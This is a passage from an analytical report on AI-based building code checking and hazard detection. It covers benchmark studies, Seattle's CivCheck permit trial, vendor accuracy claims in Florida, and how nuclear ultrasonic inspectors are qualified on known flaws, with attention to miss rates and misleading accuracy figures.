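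The stored code also gave the right results, but one of these tests was easier than it looks. The rule requires a window sill at least 36 inches high when the drop outside exceeds 72 inches, unless the window leads to a balcony. Of 182 windows, 28 passed because they led to a balcony and 20 because the drop was 72 inches or less. The other 134 failed because their sills were too low. A program that ignored sill height and failed every window with a larger drop and no balcony would have given the same 182 results.

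The second experiment tested whether the model could write the code. Alnuzha and Bloch chose four rules the system did not already contain and made five attempts at each. Two were parameter rules, which compare a stored or easily calculated value with a limit. One required a door to be at least 32 inches wide, and the other required a concrete beam's span to be less than 20 times its depth. All ten attempts worked. The other two were spatial rules, which depend on where things are relative to each other. Three of five attempts worked for the rule that bathroom doors must open outward, and only one of five worked for the rule that they must not hit furniture or plumbing fixtures. Overall, 14 of the 20 attempts succeeded.

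If both kinds of rule were equally hard, all six failures would fall on the spatial rules only about 0.5% of the time, so the difference is probably real for these four rules. But trying each rule five times adds little evidence about other rules, and the comparison covers only two rules of each kind.

In five of the six failures, the code ran but returned wrong verdicts without any warning. In the sixth, the code failed to compile (that is, the computer could not turn it into a working program). When this happens, the system sends the error message back to the language model, which gets up to three attempts, but in this case all three failed.

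The outward-opening test also could not show whether a program would catch a bathroom door that opened inward, because every bathroom door in the test building opened outward. The three successful programs raised no false alarms, but a program that passed everything would also have counted as a success.

An escape route shows why spatial rules are harder to check. To check a door, a program reads its width and compares it with 32 inches. Suppose the walk to the exit from any point in an office can be at most 28 m (an invented limit). The office is 24 m wide and 10 m deep, and its only exit is in the front right corner. A 9 m partition runs back from the middle of the front wall, leaving a 1 m gap at the rear.

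A program that measures in straight lines finds that the farthest point from the exit is the back left corner, 26 m away, and approves the office. But that line goes through the partition. The farthest point on foot is the front left corner, where a person has to walk 15 m to the end of the partition and another 15 m to the exit. That makes 30 m, so the office fails.

To calculate the maximum travel distance to an exit correctly, the program must identify which doors count as exits and which parts of the floor a person can cross. It must then find the shortest route around obstacles from every point in the room to an exit, and take the longest of those routes. A mistake at any step still produces a plausible distance.

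### Code that has to work on the next building

Fuchs and colleagues found many shortcuts of this kind, though neither they nor Alnuzha and Bloch tested an escape route. Fuchs and colleagues wanted a language model to write a checking program that anyone could then reuse on other buildings without the model. This is closer to what a permit office needs than code that works only on the building being checked.

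The language model GLM-4.7 received each rule together with the right answers for four training buildings. It wrote a program, ran it and revised it based on the errors, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the program on four validation buildings. A second AI agent diagnosed the errors and gave the first agent a hint without revealing the answers, and the first agent could try again twice. The final test used four buildings that had not been used in the earlier steps.

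The rules fall into three classes of difficulty. Checking a class 1 rule only requires reading a value from the building model. Class 2 rules depend on relationships between objects, such as which wall a door belongs to. Class 3 rules require the program to construct extra geometry, such as a wheelchair's turning circle. On the unseen buildings, the average F1 score was 0.38 for class 1, 0.57 for class 2, 0.21 for class 3 and 0.40 overall.

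The average detection rate across the 16 rules was 49%. Counting every violation equally gives about 70%, because 124 of the 263 violations were of one rule, and the program for that rule found them all. The rule was that rooms on the same storey should have floors at the same level. Neither figure predicts how often a permit office would miss a violation, since that depends on which violations applicants commit.

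The program failed most clearly on clearance in front of doors, where it missed all 69 violations across the 12 buildings, including those in buildings whose answers it had been given. The agent spent most of an hour on the rule for clear floor space, and its program missed all 42 violations. Alnuzha and Bloch also got their worst result on a clearance rule, although they used a different language model and different software. The difficulty with clearances is the finding in these two studies most likely to hold elsewhere.

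Fuchs and colleagues traced failures on seven rules to crude geometry. The programs often replaced an object with its bounding box, the smallest box that contains it. This works for a rectangular room, but the box around an L-shaped room also includes floor from neighbouring rooms, so a program can count a cupboard next door as inside the room.

Simple rules failed too. The program for slab thickness scored perfectly on the training buildings but missed all three violations in the unseen ones, because a building model stored the thickness under the German word *Dicke*. Another building model listed a riser height of 0.55 m when the real maximum was 0.18 m. The program that checked whether large rooms had two doors missed 21 of 25 violations because it relied on links between rooms and doors that some files lacked. A parameter rule is easy to check only when the parameter is stored where the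 program looks for it and its value is correct. Alnuzha and Bloch's successful programs also worked when rerun on a second building, but one more building does not cover much of this variation.

Missing data can produce either kind of error. A program that finds no thickness for a slab might skip the slab or flag it, without actually checking it in either case. Alnuzha and Bloch describe a system by Iversen and Huang that was tested on 130 clauses of the Norwegian building regulations and does not distinguish missing information from a violation. The "alert" and "manual check" labels described earlier exist for such cases.

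Fuchs and colleagues argue that geometry is not the obstacle, because the program for wheelchair turning circles scored perfectly on the unseen buildings. That score is weak evidence, since those buildings contained only two violations of the rule, and on the validation buildings the program found about one of 22. Their best result was for detecting doors and windows that the building model assigns to a different storey from their wall. The program for this check found all 33 violations in the 12 buildings without a false alarm, which makes the check a good candidate for automation.

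Averaging F1 scores by building can also hide a complete failure. When a building has no violations and the program flags none, its F1 for that building counts as 1. Three of the four unseen buildings had no slab violations, so the slab program averaged 0.75 even though it found no violations. For this reason, Fuchs and colleagues used the pooled score as their main measure, on which the slab program scored zero.

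Some of the apparent errors may come from different interpretations of a rule. For example, Solibri's check for objects inside rooms also flags rooms that do not properly touch the floor slab below, which the AI agent had little way to infer. The agent would also be marked wrong where Solibri itself was mistaken. These doubts matter less for clearances in front of doors, where the agent found none of the violations that Solibri reported.

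### Verdicts on roof drawings

Nawari and Lawal used a language model to judge the design instead of writing code to do it. For each of 15 roof projects, the model gave four verdicts, on the framing, the sheathing (the boards under the roof covering), the connections that resist wind, and the covering and edges. Each verdict was "compliant", "requires review" or "non-compliant". The experts had labelled 15 of the 60 items "compliant" and 45 "requires review".

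| Model | Reported accuracy | Items needing review that it passed (of 45) | Compliant items that it sent to review (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 96.7% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.3% | 0 | 13 |
| A program that always asks for review | 75.0% | 0 | 15 |

GPT-5 is far more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano, but it is the only one of the four models that passed items the experts wanted reviewed. It passed 11% of those items, and all the ones it passed were sheathing. GPT-4.1 nano passed none of them because it flagged almost everything for review. It would therefore be of little use to a permit office, but it would be safer than GPT-5 if nobody checked the items the model passed. Nawari and Lawal similarly prefer the cautious errors of Mistral Small 3.1 to the permissive ones of GPT-5.

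The top two scores measure different things. GPT-5.4 got all 60 verdicts right but lost 3% because its explanations and code citations sometimes differed from the expected wording. Mistral Small 3.1's 96.7% is based only on verdicts, of which it got 58 out of 60 right.

The test contained no confirmed violations, a limitation Nawari and Lawal acknowledge. It therefore measured whether a model correctly flags when it needs help, not whether it recognises a roof that breaks the code. Even if all 45 items counted as violations, GPT-5.4's perfect score would rule out only miss rates of about 6.4% or more under the zero-failure formula. That calculation also assumes the items are independent, but they came from 15 projects.

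Half the test was too easy to separate the four models, which all scored 100% on wind connections and on coverings and edges. At least 28 of the 30 items in these two areas required review. Nawari and Lawal suspect that their 15 projects did not include enough difficult details in these areas.

The 97% also excludes errors in reading the drawings. A separate image-recognition model found 88% of the labelled elements in its own test. It detected large parts such as beams more reliably than fasteners and roof connections, which help keep roofs on in Florida's hurricanes. If it misses a fastener, the language model cannot check that fastener. Nawari and Lawal have not yet tested the two stages together, so the error rate of the whole system is unknown.

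### Hazards in site photographs

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so a safety manager can show it a photograph and ask what is dangerous. Orooje and colleagues first asked GPT-4V, a 2023 model, simply to list the hazards in test photographs. It detected 66% of the 421 hazards, and only 45% of the hazards it reported were real. A model may, for example, wrongly report a fall hazard because it sees scaffolding, even though the platform has proper guardrails.

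The researchers then tested the model as part of a larger system. The system searches 1,040 labelled photographs for the five most similar to the new one and shows the model their labels. The model must then find visible evidence for each hazard from a checklist. After that, the system looks up relevant regulations and writes a report. With all these steps, it detected 89.6% of the hazards, and 93.9% of the hazards it reported were real.

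Most of the improvement came from the similar photographs, which alone brought detection to 89.8%. Replacing GPT-4V with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the full system's F1 score only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.925 and 0.928 respectively. Among these older models, the surrounding system mattered much more than the choice of model.

The checklist requires evidence of unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and an organisational failure before the system reports a hazard. This helps to prevent false alarms, but a photograph may not show all three. Applied literally, the rule could suppress a warning about an unguarded edge when no worker is nearby, although someone may walk there an hour later. Orooje and colleagues accept that the rule can make the system miss some hazards.

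Writing the final report introduced new errors. The share of reported hazards without visible support rose from 1.0% after the checklist to 6.1% after the system had added regulations and written its report, because the text sometimes mentioned hazards that the earlier step had not confirmed. Two safety professionals also judged 8.6% of the retrieved regulations irrelevant to the hazard. Citing a regulation makes a report look more authoritative, so an inspector has reason to check the citation as well as the hazard.

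The system missed hazards about three and a half times as often in blurred photographs as in good ones. It detected 93.5% of hazards in good photographs, 84.6% in dark ones, 80.6% when something partly blocked the view and 77.2% in blurred ones. Orooje and colleagues recommend rejecting poor images and asking for a new photograph or a human review, so that nobody takes a blurred image with no flags as proof that a site is safe.

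The overall detection rate mostly reflects common hazards. Slips and trips, falls, and moving objects that could strike a worker made up 70% of the 421 hazards. Only five involved possible collapse and one involved fire or explosion, too few to estimate a miss rate for either. The system also did worse when it found no similar photograph with the right label, which happened for about 10% of hazards. In those cases, the share of reported hazards without visible support rose from 3.8% to 26.3%. An unusual hazard is likely to have few similar photographs in the collection, so this weakness could matter more on a real site.

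The test favoured the system in other ways. The labelled examples and the test photographs came from the same three sources, although the researchers removed near-duplicates and kept images of the same scene together. The photographs averaged 1.6 hazards each. If routine site photographs contain fewer, a larger share of the system's flags will be false, as explained earlier. The annotators worked from the photographs, so hazards outside the frame were not counted as missed.

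### The 95% accuracy claimed for Safety AI

Safety AI is a commercial product that looks for hazards in images of building sites. Its maker, DroneDeploy, sells software for mapping and photographing sites. According to NYU Tandon's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer*, such tools detect violations of rules set by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, with 95% accuracy.

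The 95% figure comes from DroneDeploy's launch publicity. DroneDJ (2024), a drone news site, reported it on 1 October 2024 and attributed it to the company. A week later, MundoGEO's *DroneDeploy revolutionizes safety risk detection in construction with launch of Safety AI* (2024) carried the announcement, in which the company claims 95% accuracy on "visible safety risks". The later description, "OSHA violations", is broader because it includes violations that a photograph cannot show, such as a worker not having had the required training.

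In the earlier example of 100 violations in 1,000 checks, a product with "95% accuracy" could miss five violations if the figure means that it flags 95% of them, or as many as 50 if it means that 95% of all its verdicts are right. If it means that 95% of its flags are real violations, the product could miss almost any number. Before using the figure to justify fewer inspections, a buyer would need to know how many violations the product found and missed, and who decided what was a violation.

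Chen Feng, an engineering professor at New York University, calls the 95% figure encouraging but asks how to fix the other 5%. NYU Tandon reports that he sees weaknesses in spatial reasoning and in handling unusual cases, and wants human oversight. His concern about spatial reasoning fits the building-model results. It is still unclear whether the remaining 5% consists of missed hazards, false alarms or both.

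DroneDJ also quotes a DroneDeploy executive who said early users reported an 89% reduction in unsafe conditions within three weeks. This would be impressive if independent inspectors had counted the conditions before and after. If the users relied on Safety AI's own flags, both counts would omit any hazard it cannot recognise.

### Testing for misses

Benchmarks are better at showing that a checker is unfit than that it is safe. A program that misses 69 out of 69 violations is unfit to check door clearances, and more data would hardly change that. A perfect score on a few violations is much weaker evidence that a program is safe, as calculated earlier. In the unseen buildings used by Fuchs and colleagues, seven of the 15 rules with any violations had three or fewer.

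Alnuzha and Bloch recommend deliberately breaking a rule in a test building and confirming that the new code flags the violation, which requires no programming skill. In their own experiment, adding a single bathroom door that opened inward would have exposed any program that passed everything. Adding a window with a high sill above a large drop would also have covered the part of the window rule that no real window tested.

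Nawari and Lawal are more cautious about planted violations, because these may be less ambiguous than the violations in real permit drawings. Both positions are reasonable, since they concern different uses. Missing even an artificial violation is good evidence that a checker is faulty, but catching one is weaker evidence that it works, because real mistakes may be harder to see. An office could therefore use planted violations to reject bad checkers, but it should not expect the same detection rate in actual use.

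Nawari and Lawal want AI checkers tested on a collection of real drawings that reviewers have confirmed as non-compliant. Permit offices could supply these, since they regularly send drawings back for correction. The test would have to use the original PDF files, including poor scans and drawings with missing dimensions, so that it also counts a checker's errors in reading the drawings. The collection would still leave out violations that reviewers overlook.

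## Trials beside working reviewers: building permits in Seattle

The benchmarks lacked plans from real applicants, mistakes included, and decisions by the officials who normally review those plans. A trial in a permit office provides both. From March to October 2025, Seattle tested CivCheck, the tool described earlier in which AI extracts data from drawings and fixed rules then check the data. The City of Seattle published the results in 2026 with two headline figures, 87% and 92%. Recalculating both from the city's published counts gives less favorable figures.

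### How Seattle ran the trial

Seattle reviews a construction application in two stages. At intake, staff look for missing or incomplete documents. In plan review, several teams compare the design with the land use and building codes. Staff can send an application back for correction at either stage, and each round takes about a month. The trial covered "middle housing", meaning townhouses, single-family houses and other small dwellings. The median application of this kind goes through 2.6 rounds at intake and 3.7 in plan review.

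Under the plan, applicants would run their drawings through CivCheck and fix what it flagged before submitting them. City staff would then review every application as usual, so a violation CivCheck missed would delay the applicant but would not by itself get a bad design approved. A checker can be useful in this role even if it makes too many errors to be used unsupervised.

No applicant used CivCheck during the trial. CivCheck's employees loaded the applications, and city staff compared the results with their own. About 40 staff had access and at least 14 took part. The city also interviewed 20 outsiders, most of them architects, developers and designers, but it showed them a prototype with the AI switched off and without the part that checks designs against the code. The trial therefore measured how well CivCheck's results matched the reviewers', but not whether applicants would fix the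 errors it found or take a pass as proof that their design was legal.

The participants picked 34 completeness checks and 67 compliance checks that they thought software could handle. The completeness checks look for problems such as a missing topographic survey, an unsigned form or a floor plan without a scale. Of the compliance checks, 20 are about zoning, 18 about rooms, 14 about fire and smoke, and 13 about exits, stairs and guards. Only two are structural, one on design criteria and one on foundation drainage, so the trial barely covered structural engineering. In the city's focus group, structural reviewers were the most sceptical about AI.

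### Missing documents at intake

For the intake test, CivCheck examined the original versions of 29 applications that had since passed intake. Reviewers had logged 90 reasons for rejecting those versions, about three per application.

| Reviewers' reasons for rejection | Number | Share of reasons within the configured checks | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivCheck caught it | 48 | 87% | 53% |
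| CivCheck had a check for it but missed it | 7 | 13% | 8% |
| CivCheck had no check for it | 35 | Not counted | 39% |

The city's 87% detection rate covers only the checks that CivCheck was set up to perform. It is based on just 55 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%. The city does not say whether CivCheck's employees had seen the reviewers' reasons when they configured the checks. If they had, the rate on new applications would probably be lower.

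The 53% detection rate is more relevant to an applicant who wants to get through intake, because reviewers also reject applications for problems that CivCheck never looked for. One remaining problem is enough to send an application back. If an application has three problems and CivCheck catches each one independently, it has a 66% chance of catching all three at a detection rate of 87%, but only a 15% chance at 53%.

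CivCheck also flagged four applications that the reviewers had not, each for lacking a topographic survey. The city normally requires a survey in such cases, but the reviewers had waived it at their discretion, as in the basement project described earlier. An exemption for basement work could prevent one of these flags, but nobody can write down every exception in advance. The city suggests letting applications proceed when they pass most of the checks, which seems safe enough as long as a person reviews them afterwards.

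Apart from the four surveys, the city reports no omission that CivCheck found and the reviewers missed. CivCheck would help at intake by finding the same problems earlier, but there is little sign that it would make the screening more thorough.

### Missed corrections in plan review

The plan review test used 57 applications that were still under review. Reviewers did their normal zoning and structural reviews, then looked at CivCheck's verdicts. The 67 checks would have produced 3,819 verdicts if every rule had applied to every application. The city counted 1,262, about a third as many, perhaps because rules on garages or ramps do not apply to a house without them.

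CivCheck's results matched the reviewers' on 91.7% of the 1,262 checks (about 1,157). CivCheck passed something the reviewer wanted corrected in 6.4% of the checks (about 81) and flagged something the reviewer approved in 1.9% (about 24).

The miss rate is the 81 missed corrections divided by the total number of corrections that reviewers required, but the city does not give that total. The next table shows how much the rate depends on it.

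| Assumed share of checks that needed correction | Corrections in 1,262 checks | CivCheck's miss rate | CivCheck's false alarm rate | Agreement for a program that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 64% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 20% | 252 | 32% | 2.4% | 80% |
| 30% | 379 | 21% | 2.7% | 70% |
| 40% | 505 | 16% | 3.2% | 60% |

If 20% of the checks needed correction, CivCheck missed almost a third of the corrections, even though its results matched the reviewers' 92% of the time. The false alarm rate is low in every row. The miss rate would be as low as 10% only if reviewers had required corrections in 64% of the checks.

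An appendix to the city's report gives some idea of the real share. It lists 119 errors found in the sampled applications, with a percentage for each type. For example, nine breaches of the lot coverage limit are listed as 75%, which implies 12 zoning reviews. The structural percentages imply 18 reviews. Eight of the errors concern tree measurements, which were not among the 67 checks, so 111 remain.

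The percentages suggest that the list of 111 corrections covers only some of the reviews. If it were complete, CivCheck would have missed 73% of the corrections in the trial. If instead the 30 reviews were typical and each of the 57 applications had one review of each kind, there would have been about 420 corrections in total, and CivCheck would have missed about 19% of them. The 19% estimate is more plausible, but it would be too low if the city had chosen reviews with many errors. The appendix also gives reason to doubt a 10% miss rate, since lot coverage is the only configured check in it with an error rate above 64%.

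The 81 missed corrections average 1.4 per application, a figure that doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. If Seattle had accepted CivCheck's passes without a review, the average application would have gone through with more than one uncorrected problem, not counting any problems with requirements that CivCheck did not check.

The city does not break down the 81 problems by rule, so how dangerous they were is unknown. The appendix includes breaches of yard and floor area limits, which are unlikely to hurt anyone. It also includes missing or misplaced smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms, with errors for each type in eight of the 18 structural reviews. A checker that misses only zoning errors and one that misses only smoke alarm errors could have the same 91.7% agreement.

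### What agreement with a reviewer can show

A tool that predicts the reviewer's decision saves an applicant a month by avoiding another round of corrections, so for this purpose it should be judged against that decision, even if the reviewer is mistaken. For safety, it should be judged on whether it correctly determines if a design meets the code. A trial like Seattle's can measure this only as accurately as the reviewers apply the code.

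Suppose again that reviewers required corrections in 20% of the checks. Reviewers and CivCheck would then have agreed in passing 986 of them. If a second reviewer examined 100 of these at random and found three violations, the 986 would contain about 30 violations that both had missed. Counting these would raise CivCheck's miss rate from 32% to 39%, but its agreement with the original reviewers would still be 91.7%. Seattle did not report re-examining any checks that both had passed.

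The reviewers' own consistency is also unknown. As described earlier, restaurant inspectors in the same county often disagreed when they visited premises together. CivCheck's 92% agreement with reviewers is about as high as anyone could expect if two reviewers would agree on only 90% of the checks, but well short of a second reviewer's if they would agree on 99%. The city could have measured this by having two reviewers check some of the same applications separately.

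Reviewers in the trial did their own work before looking at CivCheck's verdicts, so the verdicts could not influence their first impressions. The city does not explain when reviewers recorded the "final decisions" used for the comparison. If they did so after seeing the verdicts, some may have changed their minds to match CivCheck, which would have increased the agreement.

The city also used a weaker measure, which counted silence as agreement. Reviewers commented on only 86 of the 1,262 checks, so the other 1,176 counted as agreement. Yet the city's comparison with the final decisions found about 105 disagreements. Even if all 86 comments were objections, at least 19 disagreements drew no comment. Those reviewers may have been busy or may not have opened the checks. Requiring a decision on every check would have taken reviewers more time, but it would have shown the city whether they agreed.

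CivCheck's developers kept adjusting the checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations, so the 91.7% is an average over changing versions. The city reports that the results improved but gives no figures for different dates. The last version may have been better than 91.7%, or it may have fitted the peculiarities of these 57 applications and would do worse on others. Testing a frozen version on new applications would show which. Adjusting the checks to match the reviewers can also build the reviewers' mistakes into them.

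Some errors probably came from misreading the drawings rather than from the rules. Several reviewers complained that CivCheck failed to recognise text in images and opened irrelevant documents by default. An architect in the interviews worried that the software might not find evidence of compliance in designs that plainly comply. The city does not separate these extraction errors from errors in the rules, although the first need better image reading and the second need clearer rules.

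### Why Seattle chose completeness checks

The city recommended a larger pilot for completeness checks only. Applicants could choose whether to take part, and staff would still review every application. Completeness checks scored 87% and the checks the city held back scored 92%, but the two percentages are not comparable, because the 92% includes all the compliant items that CivCheck correctly passed.

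City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, a summary for the public, argues that coverage matters as much as accuracy. Applicants save the most time when they skip an entire round of review, which happens only if the software flags every correction in advance. Checking for completeness involves a fairly small set of document requirements, while checking for compliance involves thousands of requirements in the building codes, some of which are conceptually difficult.

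To estimate the savings, the City of Seattle modelled two scenarios, both of which assume that applicants fix everything CivCheck flags.

| Median calendar days | Actual | Limited checks | Broad checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pass intake | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| To pass plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |

At intake, the "limited checks" scenario covers the 34 checks that the city tested in the trial. These would save about 25 days, almost half of the time at intake. The city's headline saving of up to 46 days comes from the "broad checks" scenario, which assumes that CivCheck automates the whole screening and that applicants submit with no completeness errors.

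The plan review figures rest on bolder assumptions. The limited scenario assumes CivCheck eliminates one zoning review and one structural review, and the broad scenario assumes it eliminates a full round by all teams. The trial did not test whether CivCheck could do either. The limited scenario shortens the median by only 15 days because an average of six teams review an application in parallel, so a faster zoning review does not save time if the drainage team takes longer.

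Even checking whether an application is complete is difficult to automate. While configuring CivCheck, the city sometimes struggled to define which projects needed which documents. It concluded that it had to clarify its requirements first, which would help applicants with or without AI. A full deployment would also need a product manager and ongoing adjustments to the checks.

Applicants worried about false alarms. Nearly all those interviewed had little tolerance for errors, and some said that confirming the AI's findings would add to their work. Most thought making the tool optional would help. An experienced architect who has to dispute the software's finding about a waived survey may reasonably prefer to go straight to a reviewer.

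City staff raised a concern more directly related to safety. Applicants might assume that a completed checklist replaces the full code, and reviewers might look only at the items on the list. A completeness pilot reduces this risk because a pass means only that the documents are there, whereas a pass on stairs or smoke alarms could lead a reviewer to skip that part of the drawing. The city didn't give this as its main reason for choosing a completeness pilot, but it is a good one, given that CivCheck passed 81 items that reviewers wanted corrected.

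### The vendor's larger figures

Clariti, a permitting software company, bought CivCheck in October 2025 and has published its own account of the trial, *How Seattle is Using AI to Address the Root Cause*. Clariti reports that CivCheck identified 83 of the 90 rejection reasons at intake. That figure wrongly adds the 35 reasons for which CivCheck had no check to the 48 it caught, perhaps because Clariti subtracted the seven misses from 90. The error raises the detection rate for all reasons from 53% to 92%.

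Clariti adds that the seven misses came from four types of rule, each fixable in less than an hour. Misses with a shared cause are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval of 76% to 94%. The fixes may well work, but a perfect score on the same 29 applications would show only that CivCheck's developers had corrected known errors.

The estimates of time saved are harder to reconcile. Clariti projects a saving of 81.3 days per permit at intake, while the city estimates about 25 days when it models the tested checks and 46 in its most optimistic scenario. Some of the gap could arise because Clariti uses averages and the city uses medians. However, Clariti attributes its totals of 1,626 days and 77 review cycles to 29 applications. These totals match its per-permit figures only when divided by 20. Dividing the days by 29 would give a saving of 56 days per permit.

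Clariti's figures for review cycles can't be right. It reports an average of 4.5 intake cycles per permit and a reduction of 3.85, which would leave 0.65, but every application would still need at least one review. The city counted an average of 2.55 cycles, so at most 1.55 per application were avoidable on average.

Clariti then scales the savings up to all of Seattle's roughly 8,400 construction permits a year to get 25,200 staff hours, but the trial included only small dwellings, which fall under a simpler code than larger buildings. Clariti adds another 75,000 hours by applying a 70% reduction in review time that it says it observed elsewhere, although Seattle measured no such reduction.

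Clariti (2025) also advertised "97%+ accuracy" when it announced its purchase of CivCheck, and said the product could support every check required for building permits. The Seattle trial ended the same month with 91.7% agreement on 67 selected rules. The 97% may come from another city or a different calculation.

Clariti's account cites an internal analysis by Seattle's building department of why applications fail. The analysis found that only 1% to 15% of applications passed on the first attempt, and that 50% to 70% of correction comments resulted from missing information or misunderstandings rather than code violations. This supports the city's decision to begin with completeness checks. The findings also suggest that many corrections in the trial were for missing notes on a drawing, so the miss rate for design violations could be higher or lower than the rate for all corrections.

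### Accuracy figures from Florida

Several Florida governments use SwiftGov, an AI plan checker from Swiftbuild.ai. Chen (2026), in *Your City's AI Checked 250 Building Code Rules*, reports an accuracy of about 80% in Titusville after a pilot with 132 projects and roughly 250 rules, and attributes the figure to a press release about the contract. The City of Titusville's *Summary of Action* (2026) records that the council approved the agreement in January 2026 at a base price of $3,000 a month, but it contains no accuracy figure, so the 80% rests on Chen's second-hand account.

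Chen takes the figure to mean that one check in five was wrong, or about 50 errors per project. It could also be the share of violations found or the share of flags that staff confirmed. The 95% claimed for Safety AI is ambiguous in the same way.

In Jacksonville, the 93% figure comes from the vendor, SwiftGov. News4JAX's *Can AI make housing more affordable?* reports that Sabrina Dugan, a co-founder, said the system reached about 93% after training on local codes. The city's director of public works similarly said accuracy started at 60% to 70% and exceeded 90% after "just a few iterations". If the city measured each iteration on the same plans, part of the improvement could come from fitting the system to those plans. The director describes the present task as "more of a sufficiency review", which sounds closer to Seattle's intake screening than to a full check of the design.

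*City of Jacksonville incorporates AI into accounting, permitting and other services* (Lister, 2026) cites a city spokesperson who confirms that the pilot covers initial permit review, but it gives no accuracy figure. Jacksonville planned to offer the system to developers as an option from 15 June 2026, with staff still making the final decision.

Dugan also made the claim, mentioned earlier, that reviews of single-family houses are at least 90% accurate. She made it to Axios, whose *How Florida cities are using AI to streamline building permits* also reports her warning that SwiftGov does not inspect construction quality and can't replace site visits. None of these accounts gives the number of violations in the plans, so the 80%, 90% and 93% figures can't be compared with each other or with Seattle's 87% and 92%.

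The Florida League of Cities advises buyers to ask vendors for accuracy figures and how they handle false positives. Its list omits the miss rate, which matters more for safety. Florida cities also have less time to look for missed violations, because a state law that took effect in July 2026 tightened review deadlines and set a five-business-day limit for certain small residential permits.

The Florida results are most impressive for speed. In Hernando County, SwiftGov helped clear a backlog of 6,000 applications after the 2024 hurricanes, and the county told Axios that review times fell from 30 days to under two hours. According to the Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights AI in Permitting* (2026), the software flags missing or noncompliant elements and sends clean applications to staff for final approval. Any violations it missed are in those clean applications. The county could estimate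 how many there are by having staff review a random sample, as described earlier, without first seeing SwiftGov's results.

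## Qualification on known flaws: ultrasonic inspection of nuclear reactors

A permit office doesn't know how many violations its plans contain, because it only has a record of the ones its reviewers found. The nuclear industry avoids this problem by testing inspectors on known flaws. Engineers put cracks of known size into pieces of pipe and steel, and inspectors have to find them before their inspections of a real reactor count. AI software has begun to go through the same tests, and in 2025 one system passed and went into use at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden.

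### Cracks in the reactor lid

A pressurised water reactor has a thick steel lid with openings, called head penetrations, for 60 to 80 metal tubes that let operators control the nuclear reaction. Crawford, Cinson and colleagues describe how stress corrosion can crack nickel-alloy tubes and let reactor water leak into the narrow gap between the tube and the lid.

The leak can do more damage than the crack, because the boric acid in the water corrodes carbon steel. In 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio happened to find a cavity in the lid. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the lessons from this near miss, continued operation might have led to a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the water cooling the nuclear fuel escapes.

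Inspectors look for such cracks while the reactor is shut down. They move a probe along the inside of each tube and record how sound waves travel through the metal. In a common technique called time-of-flight diffraction, some of the sound travels just below the surface, directly from a transmitter to a receiver. A crack tip scatters some of the remaining sound, which reaches the receiver later, and the delay shows how deep the tip is. On the analyst's screen, the tip looks like an arc. A crack that starts at the inner surface usually also disrupts the direct signal.

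EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that inspecting one lid produces about four miles of data, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch needs a closer look. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a non-profit that helped develop the AI system at Ringhals. The article cites an estimate of about 90 minutes to review one penetration. At that rate, a lid with 78 penetrations takes 117 hours. Analysts review the data in shifts around the clock while the plant waits to restart.

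### Performance tests on flawed specimens

In the 1980s, ultrasonic inspection often could not find cracks in the stainless steel pipes of US reactors, even under ideal conditions. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) recounts that plants commonly discovered large cracks only when they leaked. In 1989, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) responded by adding Appendix VIII to Section XI of its boiler and pressure vessel code. The appendix requires inspectors, procedures and equipment to demonstrate their performance on specimens with realistic flaws.

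EPRI runs these tests in Charlotte, North Carolina, for US utilities. EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) reports more than 700 mock-ups (replica components, many with deliberate flaws) and over 20,000 qualifications for more than 1,000 people and 100 procedures. The tests are blind, so candidates don't know where the flaws are. A procedure has to detect every flaw within its scope to qualify.

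An inspection can fail because of the equipment, the procedure or the person, so a good result for one of them isn't enough. At the North Anna plant in Virginia, inspectors missed five large cracks in a tapered weld, a shape not included among the standard test specimens. The plant had qualified its own method on open mock-ups, whose flaws the inspectors could study beforehand. Later modelling showed that the sound reached the inside of the pipe at 30 degrees instead of the 40 degrees the procedure specified, so even a more attentive inspector would have had the same weak signal.

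In two other cases, the equipment recorded the crack but analysts missed it. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes a 0.26-inch indication in the vessel head at Shearon Harris, which analysts missed in 2012 after working long hours in a cramped, noisy space. At Palisades, a leak in 2018 led to the discovery that analysts had overlooked a growing crack in eight inspections since 2007. Both plants used qualified procedures, but neither had a second analyst review the data independently.

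Even if each Palisades inspection had only a 50% chance of finding the crack, the probability of eight independent misses would be 0.4%. But these misses shared a cause. The analysts' training had focused on cracks on the outside of the tube, so they discounted the possibility of one on the inside. They also compared each scan only with the previous one, which hid the crack's slow growth. AI software doesn't get tired, which could help in a case like Shearon Harris. But a model that has never learned to recognise a certain kind of crack could repeat the Palisades mistake at every plant that uses it.

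### Detection by flaw size

Large cracks are usually easier to find than small ones, so a detection rate means little without the sizes of the cracks in the test. A probability-of-detection curve gives the rate for each size. Inspectors examine flaws of many sizes, and a statistician fits the curve to their hits and misses.

In an invented example, the probability of detecting a crack a millimetres deep is POD(a) = a² / (1 + a²). The detection rate is then 50% at 1 mm, 80% at 2 mm, 90% at 3 mm and 97% at 6 mm. On a test with 90 cracks of 6 mm and 10 of 1 mm, this inspection would average 93%, although it would miss half of the small cracks. On a test with 10 large cracks and 90 small ones, the same inspection would average 55%.

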